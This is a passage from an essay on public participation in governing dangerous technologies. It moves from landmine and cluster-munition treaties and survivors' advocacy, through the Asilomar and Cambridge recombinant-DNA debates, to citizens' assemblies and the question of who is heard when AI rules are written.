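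The draft that governments discussed in Brussels contained no such clause. The network and several aid organisations protested, and by the end of the meeting South Africa and the ICRC supported them. White and Rutherford also had a well-known ally in Diana. Macauley recounts in *Landmine Injuries and Human Rights* that they guided her when she met survivors in Bosnia in August 1997.

Article 6(3) of the finished treaty requires members "in a position to do so" to help with victims' care, rehabilitation, and social and economic reintegration. The campaign proposed the reintegration provision because survivors need more than surgery and an artificial limb. Diplomats can learn from a surgeon what treatment an injured leg needs, but survivors are more likely to know that employers may refuse to hire them afterwards.

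The Mine Ban Treaty was the first disarmament treaty to commit its members to help the victims of a weapon, according to Landmine Monitor (2017), the campaign's own yearly report. But the duty was weak, because a government could avoid it by saying it was not in a position to help. Williams was already asking for stronger language when she accepted the Nobel prize.

Survivors got that language in a later treaty, on cluster munitions, which are bombs or shells that scatter many smaller bomblets. Some bomblets fail to explode and lie in fields much like mines. Norway and other willing governments negotiated it in 2007 and 2008, again outside the CCW. Campaigners could speak in the meetings almost as freely as governments. A group of survivors called the Ban Advocates gave testimony and argued over the wording. One of them, Branislav Kapetanović, had lost all his limbs while clearing bomblets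 for the Serbian army. Another, Soraj Ghulam Habib, was an Afghan boy so badly injured that doctors first advised his father not to try to save him.

| | Mine Ban Treaty, 1997 | Convention on Cluster Munitions, 2008 |
|---|---|---|
| Who has to help | Members "in a position to do so" | Every member with victims on its territory, supported by members that can afford it |
| What help | Care, rehabilitation, social and economic reintegration | The same areas and psychological support, adapted to age and gender |
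| Who counts as a victim | No definition | People with physical or psychological injuries, and people who suffered economic loss, exclusion or a serious loss of rights |
| How governments must organise it | No details | A national plan with a budget and timetable, and an office in charge |
| What say survivors have | No binding duty to involve them | Governments must consult them closely and involve them actively |

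The last row turns participation into a legal duty. It gives victims a right to consultation, though not to a shared decision.

Some commentators credit the survivors for these improvements. Rutherford, who worked on both treaties, attributes them largely to the UN's disability rights convention, which governments had adopted two months before the cluster munition talks began. The two explanations are hard to separate because survivors also took part in the disability talks. People with disabilities had even more influence in those talks, since twelve representatives of their organisations joined the governments in the working group that wrote the draft.

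A treaty clause on victim assistance does not guarantee funding for it. APP's *Landmine casualties hit four-year high as treaty setbacks deepen* (2025) reports that international support for victim assistance had fallen by 23%, and that programmes closed in several countries after the United States froze its funding. Survivors can at least check what governments do with the money that remains. In El Salvador, they have monitored whether the government keeps its treaty promises, according to the Cluster Munition Coalition (2013).

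### Monitoring by campaigners

During the landmine talks, some governments wanted inspections like those for chemical weapons. The ICRC asked them not to hold up the ban over this, since governments had largely respected older bans that had no inspections. As a compromise, members report on themselves every year and can send a fact-finding mission to a member they doubt.

The campaigners filled much of the gap with *Landmine Monitor*, which they have published every year since 1999 and which names the governments that break the rules. Its researchers have no right to enter a barracks. According to Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2025), much of the evidence that Ukraine was laying mines in 2025 came from photos and videos on social media, which did not show how many mines were laid. But anyone can read the Monitor's findings, unlike much of the data that governments declare under the chemical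 weapons treaty.

Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026) summarises the 2026 edition, which reports mixed results. Of the treaty's 162 members, 94 have finished destroying their stockpiles, more than 55 million mines in all, and 157 now report having no stockpile. Since the treaty took effect, 32 members have cleared all the antipersonnel mines they knew of. But Greece and Ukraine still hold stockpiles that they should have destroyed, and mines and other explosives left over from wars killed or injured at least 6,929 people in 2025, at least 84% of them civilians.

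The Insider's *Число жертв мин достигло максимума в мире за пять лет* (2026) reports that casualties fell from 7,093 in 2020 to about 4,700 in 2022 before they began to rise again. Myanmar and Syria, which are outside the treaty, account for half of the 2025 total. Mines can kill people decades after a government stops using them, and the count includes unexploded bombs and shells, which the treaty does not ban, so the other half should not be attributed to members violating the treaty. In Syria, casualties rose because people were returning to land still full of explosives. The number of mines destroyed, 55 million, is therefore a better measure of the treaty's effect than the number of casualties.

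The publisher of these figures campaigns for the treaty, so it has a motive to make the treaty look successful and the danger look urgent. But it also reports plenty of facts that suit opponents of the ban.

### The powers that stayed outside

The United States, Russia, China, India and Pakistan never joined. The main objection to negotiating without them is that a ban ignored by the countries most likely to fight large wars may do less good than a weaker rule that everyone accepts.

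The objection depends on three quantities. Let *m* be the share of future mine use that would have come from countries willing to join a ban, and assume that they all keep their promise. Let *s* be the fraction by which the remaining countries cut their own use because the ban has given mines a bad name. The ban then prevents this share of all use:

*m* + (1 − *m*) × *s*

Suppose the countries that join a ban account for 30% of a weapon's use, while a weaker rule that every country joins would prevent 40% of it. The weaker rule prevents more if the ban has no effect on countries outside it, but the ban prevents more once those countries cut their own use by more than about 14%.

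These figures are invented, and nobody knows the true ones. But the weaker rule offered in 1996 was probably worth much less than 40%. Governments also didn't have to give it up to get the ban. The revised CCW rules still apply to countries that accepted them, including all five powers above, and Maslen and Herby describe those rules as the absolute minimum for anyone who still uses mines.

Concessions also probably would not have brought the United States in. Its delegates never promised to sign in return for a transition period, and an exception for Korea would have encouraged other governments to ask for their own. In Oslo, one government wanted permission to use mines in "exceptional circumstances for its national security". Governments rarely lay mines in any other circumstances, so that clause would have allowed most of the mine use the treaty was meant to ban.

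### The ban on nuclear weapons

The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons is a harder test of the same approach. Survivors of Hiroshima and Nagasaki had described the bombings in public for decades. The International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons brought hundreds of campaigners, including survivors, to three conferences where governments discussed what nuclear weapons do to people. In July 2017, 122 countries voted for a complete ban, and the treaty took effect in January 2021. Its preamble mentions the suffering of the bombings' survivors, using the Japanese word *hibakusha*, and two of its articles deal with helping victims and restoring damaged land.

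All nine nuclear-armed states boycotted the negotiations, and none has joined the treaty. Many members of the Mine Ban Treaty had mines and destroyed millions of them, but members of the nuclear ban treaty had no nuclear weapons to destroy. So *m* is zero, and any effect on the world's arsenals has to come through *s*, of which there is little sign so far. Treaties that the nuclear powers negotiated between themselves did remove weapons, but those treaties can end. New START, which limited American and Russian warheads, expired in February 2026, as Fujimoto and Benz note.

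The nuclear ban still gives survivors recognition and a promise of help. It obliges members to help people in their territory who were harmed by nuclear tests, and Kazakhstan and Kiribati, where other countries tested nuclear bombs, are both members. But the governments that tested those bombs have not joined the treaty, so they owe survivors nothing under it.

### Whether a ban can shame outsiders

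Supporters of both bans reply that a treaty can stigmatise a weapon even in countries that do not sign it. Maslen and Herby offer two precedents. Two major powers voted against the 1899 ban on dum-dum bullets, which expand inside the body, and several governments took decades to ratify the 1925 ban on poison gas, yet nearly all countries came to observe both. The gas example is weaker than it looks, because armies that did not use gas in the Second World War also feared retaliation in kind.

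Williams gave better evidence in 2019. Major powers outside the Mine Ban Treaty had stopped exporting mines, destroyed some of their own and avoided using them in combat. Only two governments had laid any in recent years. She was hardly a neutral judge of her own campaign, but other people can check these facts.

The years since then have been much worse. *Landmine Monitor 2026* found that Russia, Ukraine, Iran, Myanmar and North Korea had used antipersonnel mines. The United States supplied mines to Ukraine in late 2024. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026), the investigative group Bellingcat has suggested that American aircraft dropped mines in Iran in 2026, and the White House refused to comment.

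Most likely, the stigma was real but fairly easy to respect. The powers gave up mines while they were fighting few wars in which mines seemed useful, and some took them up again when that changed. A little of the stigma survives. Common Dreams' *'Truly Barbaric'* (2025) reports that Thailand accused Cambodia of laying mines along their border in 2025, and that Cambodia denied it. A government that thought mines were an ordinary weapon would have less reason to deny using them, although Cambodia is also a member of the treaty, so it would have been admitting to a violation.

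### Five withdrawals

Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania gave notice on 27 June 2025 that they were leaving the Mine Ban Treaty, which no country had left before. Finland followed on 10 July and Poland on 20 August. All five are close to Russia and gave their security as the reason. More than a hundred Nobel laureates and at least 22 member governments objected, and some 80,000 Europeans signed a petition against the withdrawals, but none of the five countries reversed its decision.

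Poland wants to acquire almost 15 million mines, and Finland plans to start producing a million in 2028, according to The National's *Landmine casualties hit five-year high as refugees return to Syria* (2026). Poland's total alone is more than a quarter of the number members have destroyed since 1999. Tamar Gabelnick, the campaign's director, doubts that mines would help much in a war dominated by drones. She may be right, but the five governments and their generals did not accept her argument.

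The treaty's rules on leaving may have made the timing of withdrawals worse. In 1997 some negotiators wanted no right to withdraw at all, because governments would be tempted to use it in a war, when the ban mattered most. The final treaty requires six months' notice, and a country at war when the six months end remains bound until the war is over. This gives a country that fears an invasion a reason to leave while it is still at peace. Ukraine had waited too long to do that. In July 2025 it announced that it was suspending the treaty for the duration of its war with Russia, which the treaty does not permit, and it has since made and laid mines, including some dropped from drones.

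Five of the 167 members have left, or 3%, and other countries are still joining, including Lebanon, which joined in the middle of a conflict. If the negotiators had accepted the clause about exceptional circumstances, Poland and Finland might have stayed in and bought the same mines, so a larger membership would not have meant fewer mines. But the withdrawals give the main objection more force than it had in 1997. Russia stayed out, which left its mines outside the rules, and its conduct also drove some of its neighbours out. An agreement to slow down AI would be vulnerable in the same way if a leading country refused to join and its rivals began to feel threatened.

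### Autonomous weapons

Campaigners have tried to repeat their success, this time with autonomous weapons. Once activated, these weapons can select and attack targets without anyone approving the strike. The person who activated one may not know what it will hit or when (Anews, *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?*, 2026). A remotely piloted drone is not autonomous if the pilot decides when to fire.

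The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots began in April 2013, with veterans of the landmine campaign among its leaders. In July 2015, more than a thousand AI and robotics researchers, soon followed by many more, joined in by signing an open letter published by the Future of Life Institute. They called for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control, and argued that most AI researchers did not want to build such weapons, just as most chemists did not want to build chemical weapons. The letter listed the researchers separately from other supporters, such as the physicist Stephen Hawking. The AI employees who claimed a right to warn in 2024 also listed their endorsers separately.

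A broad coalition of campaigners, researchers, the ICRC, the Pope and the UN secretary-general has asked for binding rules, but the talks take place under the CCW, where a single country can block a decision. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots accused the United States, Russia and a few others of using that power in 2021 to stop negotiations on a treaty. In 2023, members gave a group of government experts until 2026 to continue the discussion, meeting ten days a year, according to Stop Killer Robots' *2023 CCW falls short of the UN Secretary-General and ICRC calls* (2023). Reaching Critical Will (2025) reports that some governments also used procedure to prevent debate, for instance by refusing to confirm the rules for a meeting.

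In September 2026 the experts agreed on elements of a possible set of rules, but not on whether these should be legally binding. That question was left to the CCW's review conference in Geneva from 16 to 20 November. Brazil, Austria, Mexico and four other countries proposed formal negotiations on a binding agreement, and about 100 governments wanted binding rules soon. The United States, Russia and Israel were opposed, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*.

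The delegates finished after four in the morning on 21 November. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that they gave the experts two more years to write an international instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's head of disarmament, called this a "significant achievement" and pointed out that a binding treaty was still possible, but the ICRC regretted a missed opportunity. Both have a point. The experts may now write rules instead of only discussing them, but any government that opposed binding rules in 2026 can do so again in 2028.

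Some observers and former military officials think governments should prepare to negotiate elsewhere, according to InfoCom's *ΟΗΕ* (2026), a Greek news report. In October 2026, 163 countries backed a UN resolution in favour of negotiations, slightly more than the 157 that had supported a similar resolution on landmines in December 1996. But countries that support negotiations may not sign the resulting treaty, as when the United States proposed the landmine resolution but never signed the landmine treaty.

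Three differences from landmines would make a walkout less effective this time. Armies could give up mines more easily than they could fall behind in automation, which is already spreading in the wars in Ukraine and the Middle East. Compliance is also harder to check, because a deminer can dig up a mine, but the same drone may be autonomous or not depending on its software. And the campaign has few people who can do what White and Kapetanović did. A man who loses his leg to a mine knows what injured him, but someone injured by a drone usually can't find out whether a person or a program initiated the attack, and public information often doesn't settle it either.

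Campaigners still have reasons to seek a binding treaty. LB.ua's *Росія заблокувала домовленість про обмеження автономної зброї під час переговорів в ООН* (2026) reports that even Ukraine, which depends on drones, supported or was open to a binding protocol. A treaty among willing countries would also stop its members from building and selling autonomous weapons, and give other countries a standard to copy. Fujimoto and Benz describe a more modest option, confidence-building measures, in which rival governments tell one another more about their military AI without accepting limits. The powers that blocked binding rules might agree to that. Governments can pursue both, as they did with mines. Campaigners would lose little if the United States and Russia exchanged information while Brazil and Austria wrote a ban.

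## What ordinary citizens can contribute to technical decisions

Landmine survivors could tell diplomats things that surgeons and generals did not know. Nobody has that kind of experience with a new technology yet. In the early 1970s, biologists learned to join genes from different organisms, a technique called recombinant DNA. It could lead to new drugs, such as insulin made by engineered bacteria, but a gut bacterium with a gene from a cancer virus might also spread a new disease. At first, scientists decided among themselves how careful to be. Then, in one American city, a board that included a nun, a nurse and a former mayor checked their conclusions.

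### The scientists' meeting at Asilomar

In July 1974 a group of leading biologists publicly asked their colleagues to hold off on the experiments that seemed most dangerous. The request had no legal force, but The Scientist's *Another Asilomar* describes the resulting moratorium as widely accepted. The moratorium led to a February 1975 meeting of researchers at the Asilomar conference centre in California to work out how to resume the experiments safely.

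*Money and murder* (Cobb, 2025) describes the 150 or so people who came as mostly American scientists, along with representatives of companies and government agencies and 16 journalists. A few lawyers also came and warned that if the researchers were not careful, less well-informed people would step in, according to WBHM's *50 years after a seminal conference, big questions about biotechnology remain*. The organisers invited nobody to speak for the laboratories' neighbours, or for the technicians and cleaners who would probably be the first to catch an escaped germ.

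The Asilomar organisers also limited the agenda to biological hazards and left out ethics. The encyclopedia article *Asilomar Conference* explains that this helped to justify letting scientists govern themselves, on the grounds that only scientists could solve a technical problem. Some participants wanted no regulation at all, while others wanted public input and an explicit ban on biological weapons. *Scientists Came Together to Set Biosafety Standards at Asilomar* (South Seattle Emerald, 2025) reports that the organisers had excluded weapons because they feared an alarmist overreaction, although their stated reason was that the Biological Weapons Convention already covered the subject. But the Soviet Union, which had signed the convention and sent three scientists to Asilomar, was planning secret weapons work with the new technique.

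The participants did better on accidents. They agreed that riskier experiments needed stricter containment, and that laboratories should combine physical barriers, such as controlled airflow, with bacteria too weak to live outside. If a germ escapes from a laboratory in one year out of 100, and a weakened strain would independently have a one in 10,000 chance of surviving outside, a surviving escape happens in one year out of a million. In June 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds much of American medical research, issued guidelines that set four levels of physical containment, from P1 to P4. The Embryo Project Encyclopedia traces these guidelines to the meeting.

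### The Cambridge review board

Harvard University wanted to build a P3 laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, and some of its own biologists objected. The city council held two hearings before overflow audiences, the first on the day the NIH released its guidelines. At the second, on 7 July 1976, the council voted 5–4 for a three-month "good faith" moratorium on P3 and P4 experiments and asked for a review board, according to Science for the People's *Current Opinion*.

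In a letter for the City of Cambridge (1976), city manager James Sullivan explained how he chose the board's members. He named nine residents, including a structural engineer, a businessman who had been mayor, a former councillor, and a nun who was secretary to a hospital's board. He had rejected a mix of supporters, opponents and neutral citizens because he expected the two camps to spend their time trying to sway the rest. He also rejected a board of scientists, because scientists were the ones disagreeing and he doubted he could find any without preconceived views.

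The board was "lay" only in that it had no geneticists. One member was a doctor certified in infectious diseases, another was a public health nurse, and the city's health commissioner chaired it. Sullivan had also picked all the members, so they were not a random sample of Cambridge residents.

The board could hire consultants and ask Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) for laboratory plans and safety reports. It heard 75 hours of testimony from at least 35 people and deliberated for another 25 hours, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Testing ‘God’s Law’*. It unanimously concluded that P3 research could go ahead under rules slightly stricter than the NIH's.

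| Addition to the NIH guidelines | Danger it would reduce |
|---|---|
| A safety manual and compulsory training for laboratory staff | Careless accidents |
| Weakened bacteria in every P3 experiment | A germ that escapes and survives |
| Tests of new organisms against common antibiotics | An infection that doctors cannot treat |
| Checks for the organism in workers' intestines, as far as technology allows | An escape that nobody notices |
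| Full investigation of unusual illnesses among staff | An outbreak that doctors recognise too late |
| Technicians and an outside resident on each university's safety committee | Scientists who judge only their own work |

In February 1977 the council voted nine to none to write nearly all of this into law. The Harvard Crimson's *DNA Is Here to Stay* reports that even Mayor Alfred Vellucci, who had fought for a ban, voted for it. The City of Cambridge's *Ordinance for the Use of Recombinant DNA Molecule Technology* (1977) banned P4 work, set up a permanent committee to oversee the research, and allowed the city to fine violators $200 a day and close their laboratories. The city's *Recombinant DNA Ordinance* (2022) keeps the committee under a slightly different name.

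The reaction of experts to the Cambridge board suggests that lay people can judge technical risk. The biologists George Wald and Matthew Meselson were on opposite sides of the dispute, but both told The Harvard Crimson that the board had impressed them. Wald thought it had "exercised sober judgement", according to the newspaper's article *DNA Eventually*. The lack of any known outbreak from this research in Cambridge is weaker evidence, since the work might have been just as safe without the extra rules.

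So lay people can sometimes do this, but the board's members had help estimating the chance of an epidemic. They spent a hundred hours on one question, had a doctor among them, and listened to scientists who contradicted each other. They needed to judge which arguments held up under questioning and which precautions were worth the trouble, and a structural engineer or a nurse can do that without knowing how to splice a gene.

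The Cambridge case has limits as a model. Cambridge could inspect and close laboratories within its borders, but it had no power over research elsewhere. Officials in neighbouring Somerville later proposed an ordinance to forbid the P3 work Cambridge allowed, as The Harvard Crimson's *Somerville Officials Debate DNA Law* reports. Different towns may reasonably accept different risks, but a germ that escaped in one could spread to another. The Cambridge board could also hear from experts on both sides. If every informed scientist had worked for Harvard and agreed with it, the board would have had far more trouble finding the weak points in Harvard's case.

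### How a citizens' panel works

A citizens' panel, also called a civic or citizens' assembly, is a small group of lay people, often drawn by lot, who hear evidence, deliberate and report. Organisers have held more than a thousand such exercises worldwide, according to DemocracyNext's *How can DelibTech strengthen citizens’ capacities to deliberate?*. In the spring of 2026, for example, a panel met in Snohomish County, north of Seattle, to advise the county council on how its staff should use AI.

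The nonprofit Civic Genius ran the assembly. Barrett and Greene report that it mailed 15,000 invitations to people on voter and tax records, and delivered about 250 more by hand to social service organisations to reach people without a permanent address. It then chose members from those who replied to make the group resemble the county. If a fifth of residents are over 65 but two fifths of the volunteers are, organisers using this method fill only eight of 40 seats from that age group. They can correct for age, sex and race because they know the right proportions. Interest in AI is harder to correct for, and people who answer a letter about it probably care more about the subject than people who ignore the letter.

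KNKX's *Snohomish County looks to its residents for AI policy* (2026) reports that 29 of a planned 40 members took part. Each received $500, and the organisers provided childcare. Lawyers, computing experts and company leaders gave presentations and answered questions. Facilitators then led small-group discussions, and their job was to keep everyone on the subject and stop a few confident people from doing all the talking. Members wrote proposals, commented on one another's, and voted anonymously. A proposal needed 80% support to pass.

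A panel of 29 people is too small to measure public opinion. Even if it were a perfect random sample, the margin of error would be about 18 percentage points. But panel members give their views after learning about the subject and arguing with people who disagree, whereas poll respondents have often never considered it. Panel members can also propose answers that no pollster thought to offer.

In a deliberative poll, researchers survey a sample of people before and after they deliberate, and also survey a control group that does not deliberate. In October 2025, Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* compared 202 Americans who had discussed Colorado's AI law with 273 who had not. A difference of more than about 9 percentage points between the two groups' final answers to a question is unlikely to be due to chance. The lab also compared 52 participants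 from Colorado with 67 controls. For these smaller groups the threshold is about 18 points, so the poll could easily have missed real changes of mind among the people the law covered.

### What the Snohomish assembly proposed

The assembly passed 35 recommendations. Its members wanted county staff to disclose when they use AI to answer residents' emails, and they wanted people to make all final decisions. They also asked for an oversight board of technical experts, residents and county employees.

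One group proposed that the county stop using any AI system with an error rate above 15%, and others thought 5% was more appropriate. An auditor can measure how often a system is wrong, but that measurement doesn't determine how many mistakes the public should accept. A single limit is still crude, because a wrong question during an emergency call can do more harm than a letter with spelling mistakes. The members seem to have noticed this, since one of them, Mhindra Lukka, said they wanted the oversight board to classify each system by its risk.

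The closest vote was on whether the county should use AI only to help employees, not to replace entire departments or types of job. It failed with 79% support. If all 29 members voted, 23 supported it, and one more vote would have carried it. The list of 35 recommendations doesn't show how close the members came to agreeing on jobs.

Some members changed their minds. Hillary Moralez had hoped to "basically just stop everything" but came to see that AI could help with translation. Dhruv Raithatha, a software engineer who uses AI every day, began to think more about its social effects. These are just two people, but a poll would have recorded only their first opinions.

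### Exercises that companies and universities ran

Companies have asked the public about AI for several years. Meta was the first private company to commission a deliberative poll about its own products, according to Democracy Technologies, and Anthropic consulted the public on principles for its models. Rose (2026), who worked on Meta's programme, says in *Toward Representative AI Governance* that people saw many of the early projects as "nice to have", which made it easy to keep them separate from real decisions.

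The largest recent forum of this kind took place in November 2025, when Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab brought together 503 people from the United States and India to discuss AI agents, which can carry out tasks for a user. Meta, Microsoft, Cohere, Oracle, PayPal and DoorDash took part as partners. Academics and nonprofits checked the briefing materials for balance, and some of them answered participants' questions, according to the lab's *People Shaping AI*. Participants were happy to let agents do low-risk tasks but wary of medical and financial ones. They became more open to the riskier uses with safeguards, such as having to approve an action before the agent completes it.

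That condition is the most useful result, because a company can build it into a product. Yet Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents*, updated four months later, mentions no product that Meta changed in response. The companies called the findings important and planned another forum.

In the same month, the Swiss university EPFL organised an assembly with the University of Geneva. EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) combines 20 proposals from 40 citizens with a survey of 734 residents of French-speaking Switzerland. Using both is sensible because the survey can show how common a worry is and the assembly can suggest what to do about it.

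### Who sets the question

Whoever organises a panel can decide a good deal in advance by choosing the questions. Meta lists two guiding questions for the forum, one about the right uses of agents and the other about the uses people value most. Someone who thinks companies should not yet build such agents would have had trouble answering either.

In Snohomish, Jessica Rhodes complained that facilitators kept steering the group away from the environmental effects of data centres. Civic Genius replied that it had to concentrate on what the county directly controls. That is a fair reason, but it means that an assembly on county software provides little evidence of whether residents want AI development to continue at its present speed. In the end, Rhodes and a few others wrote their own environmental proposals, which the facilitators agreed to add to the report as an appendix.

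The members were writing rules for county employees but did not hear from any of them either, because the county executive had kept staff away to protect the assembly's independence. The Cambridge board's arrangement was better because it could seek out information itself instead of relying on what the organisers supplied. Phillip Sharp, a biologist at MIT, recalls in *From Controversy to Cure* that he hosted the board's members and explained what the researchers planned to do. Hearing from interested parties is safe as long as someone with other interests can answer them.

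Outside reviewers can catch slanted briefing materials, as they were meant to do at the Stanford forum. They help less when the question itself is too narrow, so citizen panels should be able to add topics and call their own witnesses. Excluding citizens would not solve this problem, because experts can also set too narrow a question. The scientists who planned Asilomar chose its question, and the statement accompanying the meeting's declaration mentioned biological weapons only weakly, according to the South Seattle Emerald.

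### What happens to the recommendations

Snohomish council members said they would consider turning the recommendations into law. The council recognised the assembly's work in July (Richmond, 2026, *Snohomish County Council recognizes civic assembly's work on AI*), but it does not seem to have adopted any of the proposals since. The European Commission made a similarly cautious promise in November 2026, when about 150 randomly selected citizens gave it 23 recommendations on democracy, some of them about technology. The Commission said these would inform its work (The Brussels Times, *EU citizens demand tougher safeguards for democracy*), and it would be hard to prove that it had broken such a promise.

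Cambridge's council took its board more seriously, probably because doing nothing would have left a dispute unresolved. It had stopped the research, two famous universities wanted to restart it, and the council was almost evenly split, so it needed a decision both sides could accept. Snohomish County was already using AI in many services and would carry on if its council did nothing. One member of the assembly saw the list of tools and asked why the members were even there.

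Frazier (2026), in *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI*, proposes that a panel of a hundred Americans, chosen at random for two-year terms, select three "constitutions", documents that describe how an AI model should behave. A developer that wanted federal contracts would have to train a model to follow one of them, so the panel would share in the decision rather than only advise. But experts from government and industry would write the panel's training materials, and a government centre would assess the candidate constitutions. Giving a panel more power also gives anyone with an interest in the result more reason to influence what it reads.

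Governments shouldn't have to obey every panel. The 29 people in Snohomish may resemble their neighbours, but the neighbours did not elect them and cannot vote them out. An elected council can reasonably reject their advice because it costs too much or would not work. But the council owes them a public answer to each recommendation, with reasons, by a date it sets before the panel meets. This would require little of the council and would let everyone see which advice it had ignored.

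### Whether panels are too slow for AI

The Snohomish council voted to hold its assembly in July 2025 and received the report a year later, according to HeraldNet's *Help the county write rules for AI’s robots* (2026). A British public dialogue took more than two years. Its research began in November 2023, and the government published it in January 2026 (Seaman, Bellamy and Radukic, *AI Skills for Life and Work*, 2026). The advice can also become outdated. Colorado has replaced the law that Stanford's participants discussed in October 2025. A policy working group that included the head of the state's Chamber of Commerce had agreed on the changes, according to The Sum & Substance's *Working group reaches consensus on fixes to Colorado AI regulations*.

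Most of that time goes into planning, recruitment and publication, not deliberation. The Snohomish assembly met for three weekends. The University of Edinburgh's *Citizens’ assembly key to giving public a voice on AI* recommends a standing assembly for Britain, which could skip much of the preparation. That recommendation came from a meeting of stakeholders, not from a random sample of the public. Frazier's council would also be a standing body, and its members would train for three months before starting. However, members who serve for years become less like the public they came from, and lobbyists have longer to get to know them.

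Even a standing panel could not handle an emergency such as the break-in at Hugging Face, where somebody has to act within hours. The essay *What an AI citizens’ assembly should and should not decide* argues that it should not have to. Assemblies are good at deciding what a society values and how much risk it will accept for the sake of those values, and those judgments don't change with every new model. A panel could decide in advance, for instance, that developers must stop training if independent evaluators estimate from their tests that the chance of a catastrophe is above a certain level. The evaluators would then apply the limit without calling the panel back. This works as long as the tests measure what the panel had in mind, so the panel should review the tests whenever they change.

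The citizen board in Cambridge took more than four months to report instead of the planned two, but the delay added no danger because the experiments had stopped. Frontier AI developers could give citizens time in the same way, but they would have to agree to the kind of slowdown that the citizens would be discussing.

### A panel for the whole world

No city or county can set the pace of frontier AI. In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, political scientist Landemore (2026) and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's former digital minister, therefore call for a citizens' assembly that represents all of humanity and is independent of developers and governments. They see the race between companies, and the one between the United States and China, as assurance games in which each side would slow down if it trusted the other to do the same. They argue that this trust requires verification and a witness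 whom all sides find credible. In their view, evaluators whom the companies engage, and who apply the companies' own limits, cannot reassure a rival government.

An assembly could propose limits that no company or government had written for its own benefit. It would still need inspectors, because it could not find out for itself whether a laboratory was secretly training a model. It would also have no equivalent of the Cambridge council, which could close a building, so its influence would depend on governments promising beforehand to respond.

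Random selection may be the hardest part for the countries leading in AI to accept. A thousand people drawn evenly from the world's population would include roughly 180 Indians, 170 Chinese and 40 Americans. The US government is unlikely to let such a group decide how fast American companies may work. But if the danger is extinction, Americans are also only about 4% of the people at risk.

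## Who is heard when AI rules are written

Citizens and companies can both say they took part in a decision, even when they had very different amounts of power over it. A county council can ignore the citizens who advise it, but a government that wants a company's signature has to write something the company will sign. Sherry Arnstein had advised the US government on involving residents in its programmes for poor neighbourhoods. Her paper *A Ladder of Citizen Participation* (1969) ranks forms of participation by how much power participants have over the result.

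| Rung | What happens |
|---|---|
| 8. Citizen control | Participants run the programme themselves |
| 7. Delegated power | Participants hold most of the votes, or a veto |
| 6. Partnership | Participants and officials negotiate and share the decision |
| 5. Placation | Participants get a few seats, but officials can overrule them |
| 4. Consultation | Officials ask for views and then decide |
| 3. Informing | Officials explain what they are going to do |
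| 2. Therapy | Officials treat the participants' attitudes as the problem |
| 1. Manipulation | Officials seat people on a powerless committee to show that they have support |

Arnstein called the bottom two rungs of her ladder of citizen participation non-participation and the next three tokenism. Someone who can only attend a meeting about AI is on the third rung, and someone who can comment on a draft is on the fourth. People who help write the draft are on the fifth if someone else can overrule them and on the sixth if not. Voting can put them on the sixth or higher if they have enough votes to affect the result.

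She was writing about residents dealing with a city government, and she admitted that neither group was as uniform as a ladder implies. AI policy involves a third group, because companies often stand on a different rung from the public in the same process. The ladder also measures only power, and people with full control can still write a bad rule. But it shows quite clearly how much the recent attempts to govern AI differed.

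| Process | AI developers | Civil society and other outsiders | Who settled the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Senate forums, 2023 | Spoke by invitation | Spoke by invitation | Four senators |
| EU code of practice, 2024–25 | Commented, met the drafters separately, could refuse to sign | Commented | Independent experts, subject to official approval |
| White House accord, 2026 | Signed, and could have refused | Did not sign | The president and six companies |
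| UN scientific panel, 2026 | Supplied much of the evidence | Researchers wrote the report | The panel, with an unclear role for governments |
| UN Global Dialogue, 2026 | Could attend and speak | Could attend and speak, and led some sessions | The governments chairing it |

### The Senate's closed forums

In the autumn of 2023 Chuck Schumer, then Senate majority leader, held nine closed-door AI Insight Forums, where more than 150 invited guests spoke to senators. The first forum, on 13 September, had 22 guests and an audience of more than 60 senators. About half of the guests led or had led technology companies, including Musk, Zuckerberg, Altman and Bill Gates. The rest included the heads of the largest American union federation and a screenwriters' union, civil rights leaders, and researchers who study how AI systems fail.

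The meetings included outsiders but were closed to the press and the public. That June, Merve Hickok and Marc Rotenberg of the Center for AI and Digital Policy, writing with the youth organisation Encode Justice, had asked Schumer to open the meetings and to consider people harmed by badly designed AI systems. Encode Justice later helped to organise *Pacing the Frontier* under the name Encode AI. Schumer kept the meetings closed. The Senate published written statements from many guests but no full record of the discussions.

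In May 2024 Schumer and three colleagues published a roadmap for AI policy, which recommended that the government spend at least $32 billion a year on AI research outside defence. Hickok and Rotenberg (2026) complain in *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI* that the roadmap contains little about guardrails and mentions data centres once. The senators also wanted developers and employers to consult unions and civil society as they build and use AI, which may reflect the views of the union leaders they had consulted.

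The chief executives and the union leaders had the same formal standing, because four senators wrote the text and nobody else had a vote. But the guest list favoured the companies, and without a record, outsiders cannot check whose arguments convinced the senators.

### The EU code of practice

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 requires developers of general-purpose models to document them and, for the most capable models, to assess and reduce serious risks. A voluntary code of practice explains how to do this, and signing it is the easiest way for developers to show that they comply with the law.

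Thirteen independent experts, including Bengio, led the drafting from autumn 2024 to July 2025. About a thousand participants from companies, universities, civil society and elsewhere could comment on three drafts. The law lets the EU's AI Office invite developers and national authorities to "participate" in drawing up a code, while civil society and academics "may support the process". Developers also had their own workshops with the experts. In 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, which campaign against corporate lobbying, concluded from interviews with insiders and lobbying papers that this gave the companies privileged access. Nobody disputes that the separate workshops took place.

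The second draft of the code required developers to assess the risk of large-scale discrimination. In the third draft, the experts moved it to a list of optional risks, and civil society groups and several members of the European Parliament protested. They seem to have recovered part of what they had lost. The final code requires developers to consider risks to fundamental rights when they look for serious dangers, but discrimination is not among the four risks they must always assess, which are chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, loss of human control, cyberattacks, and harmful manipulation.

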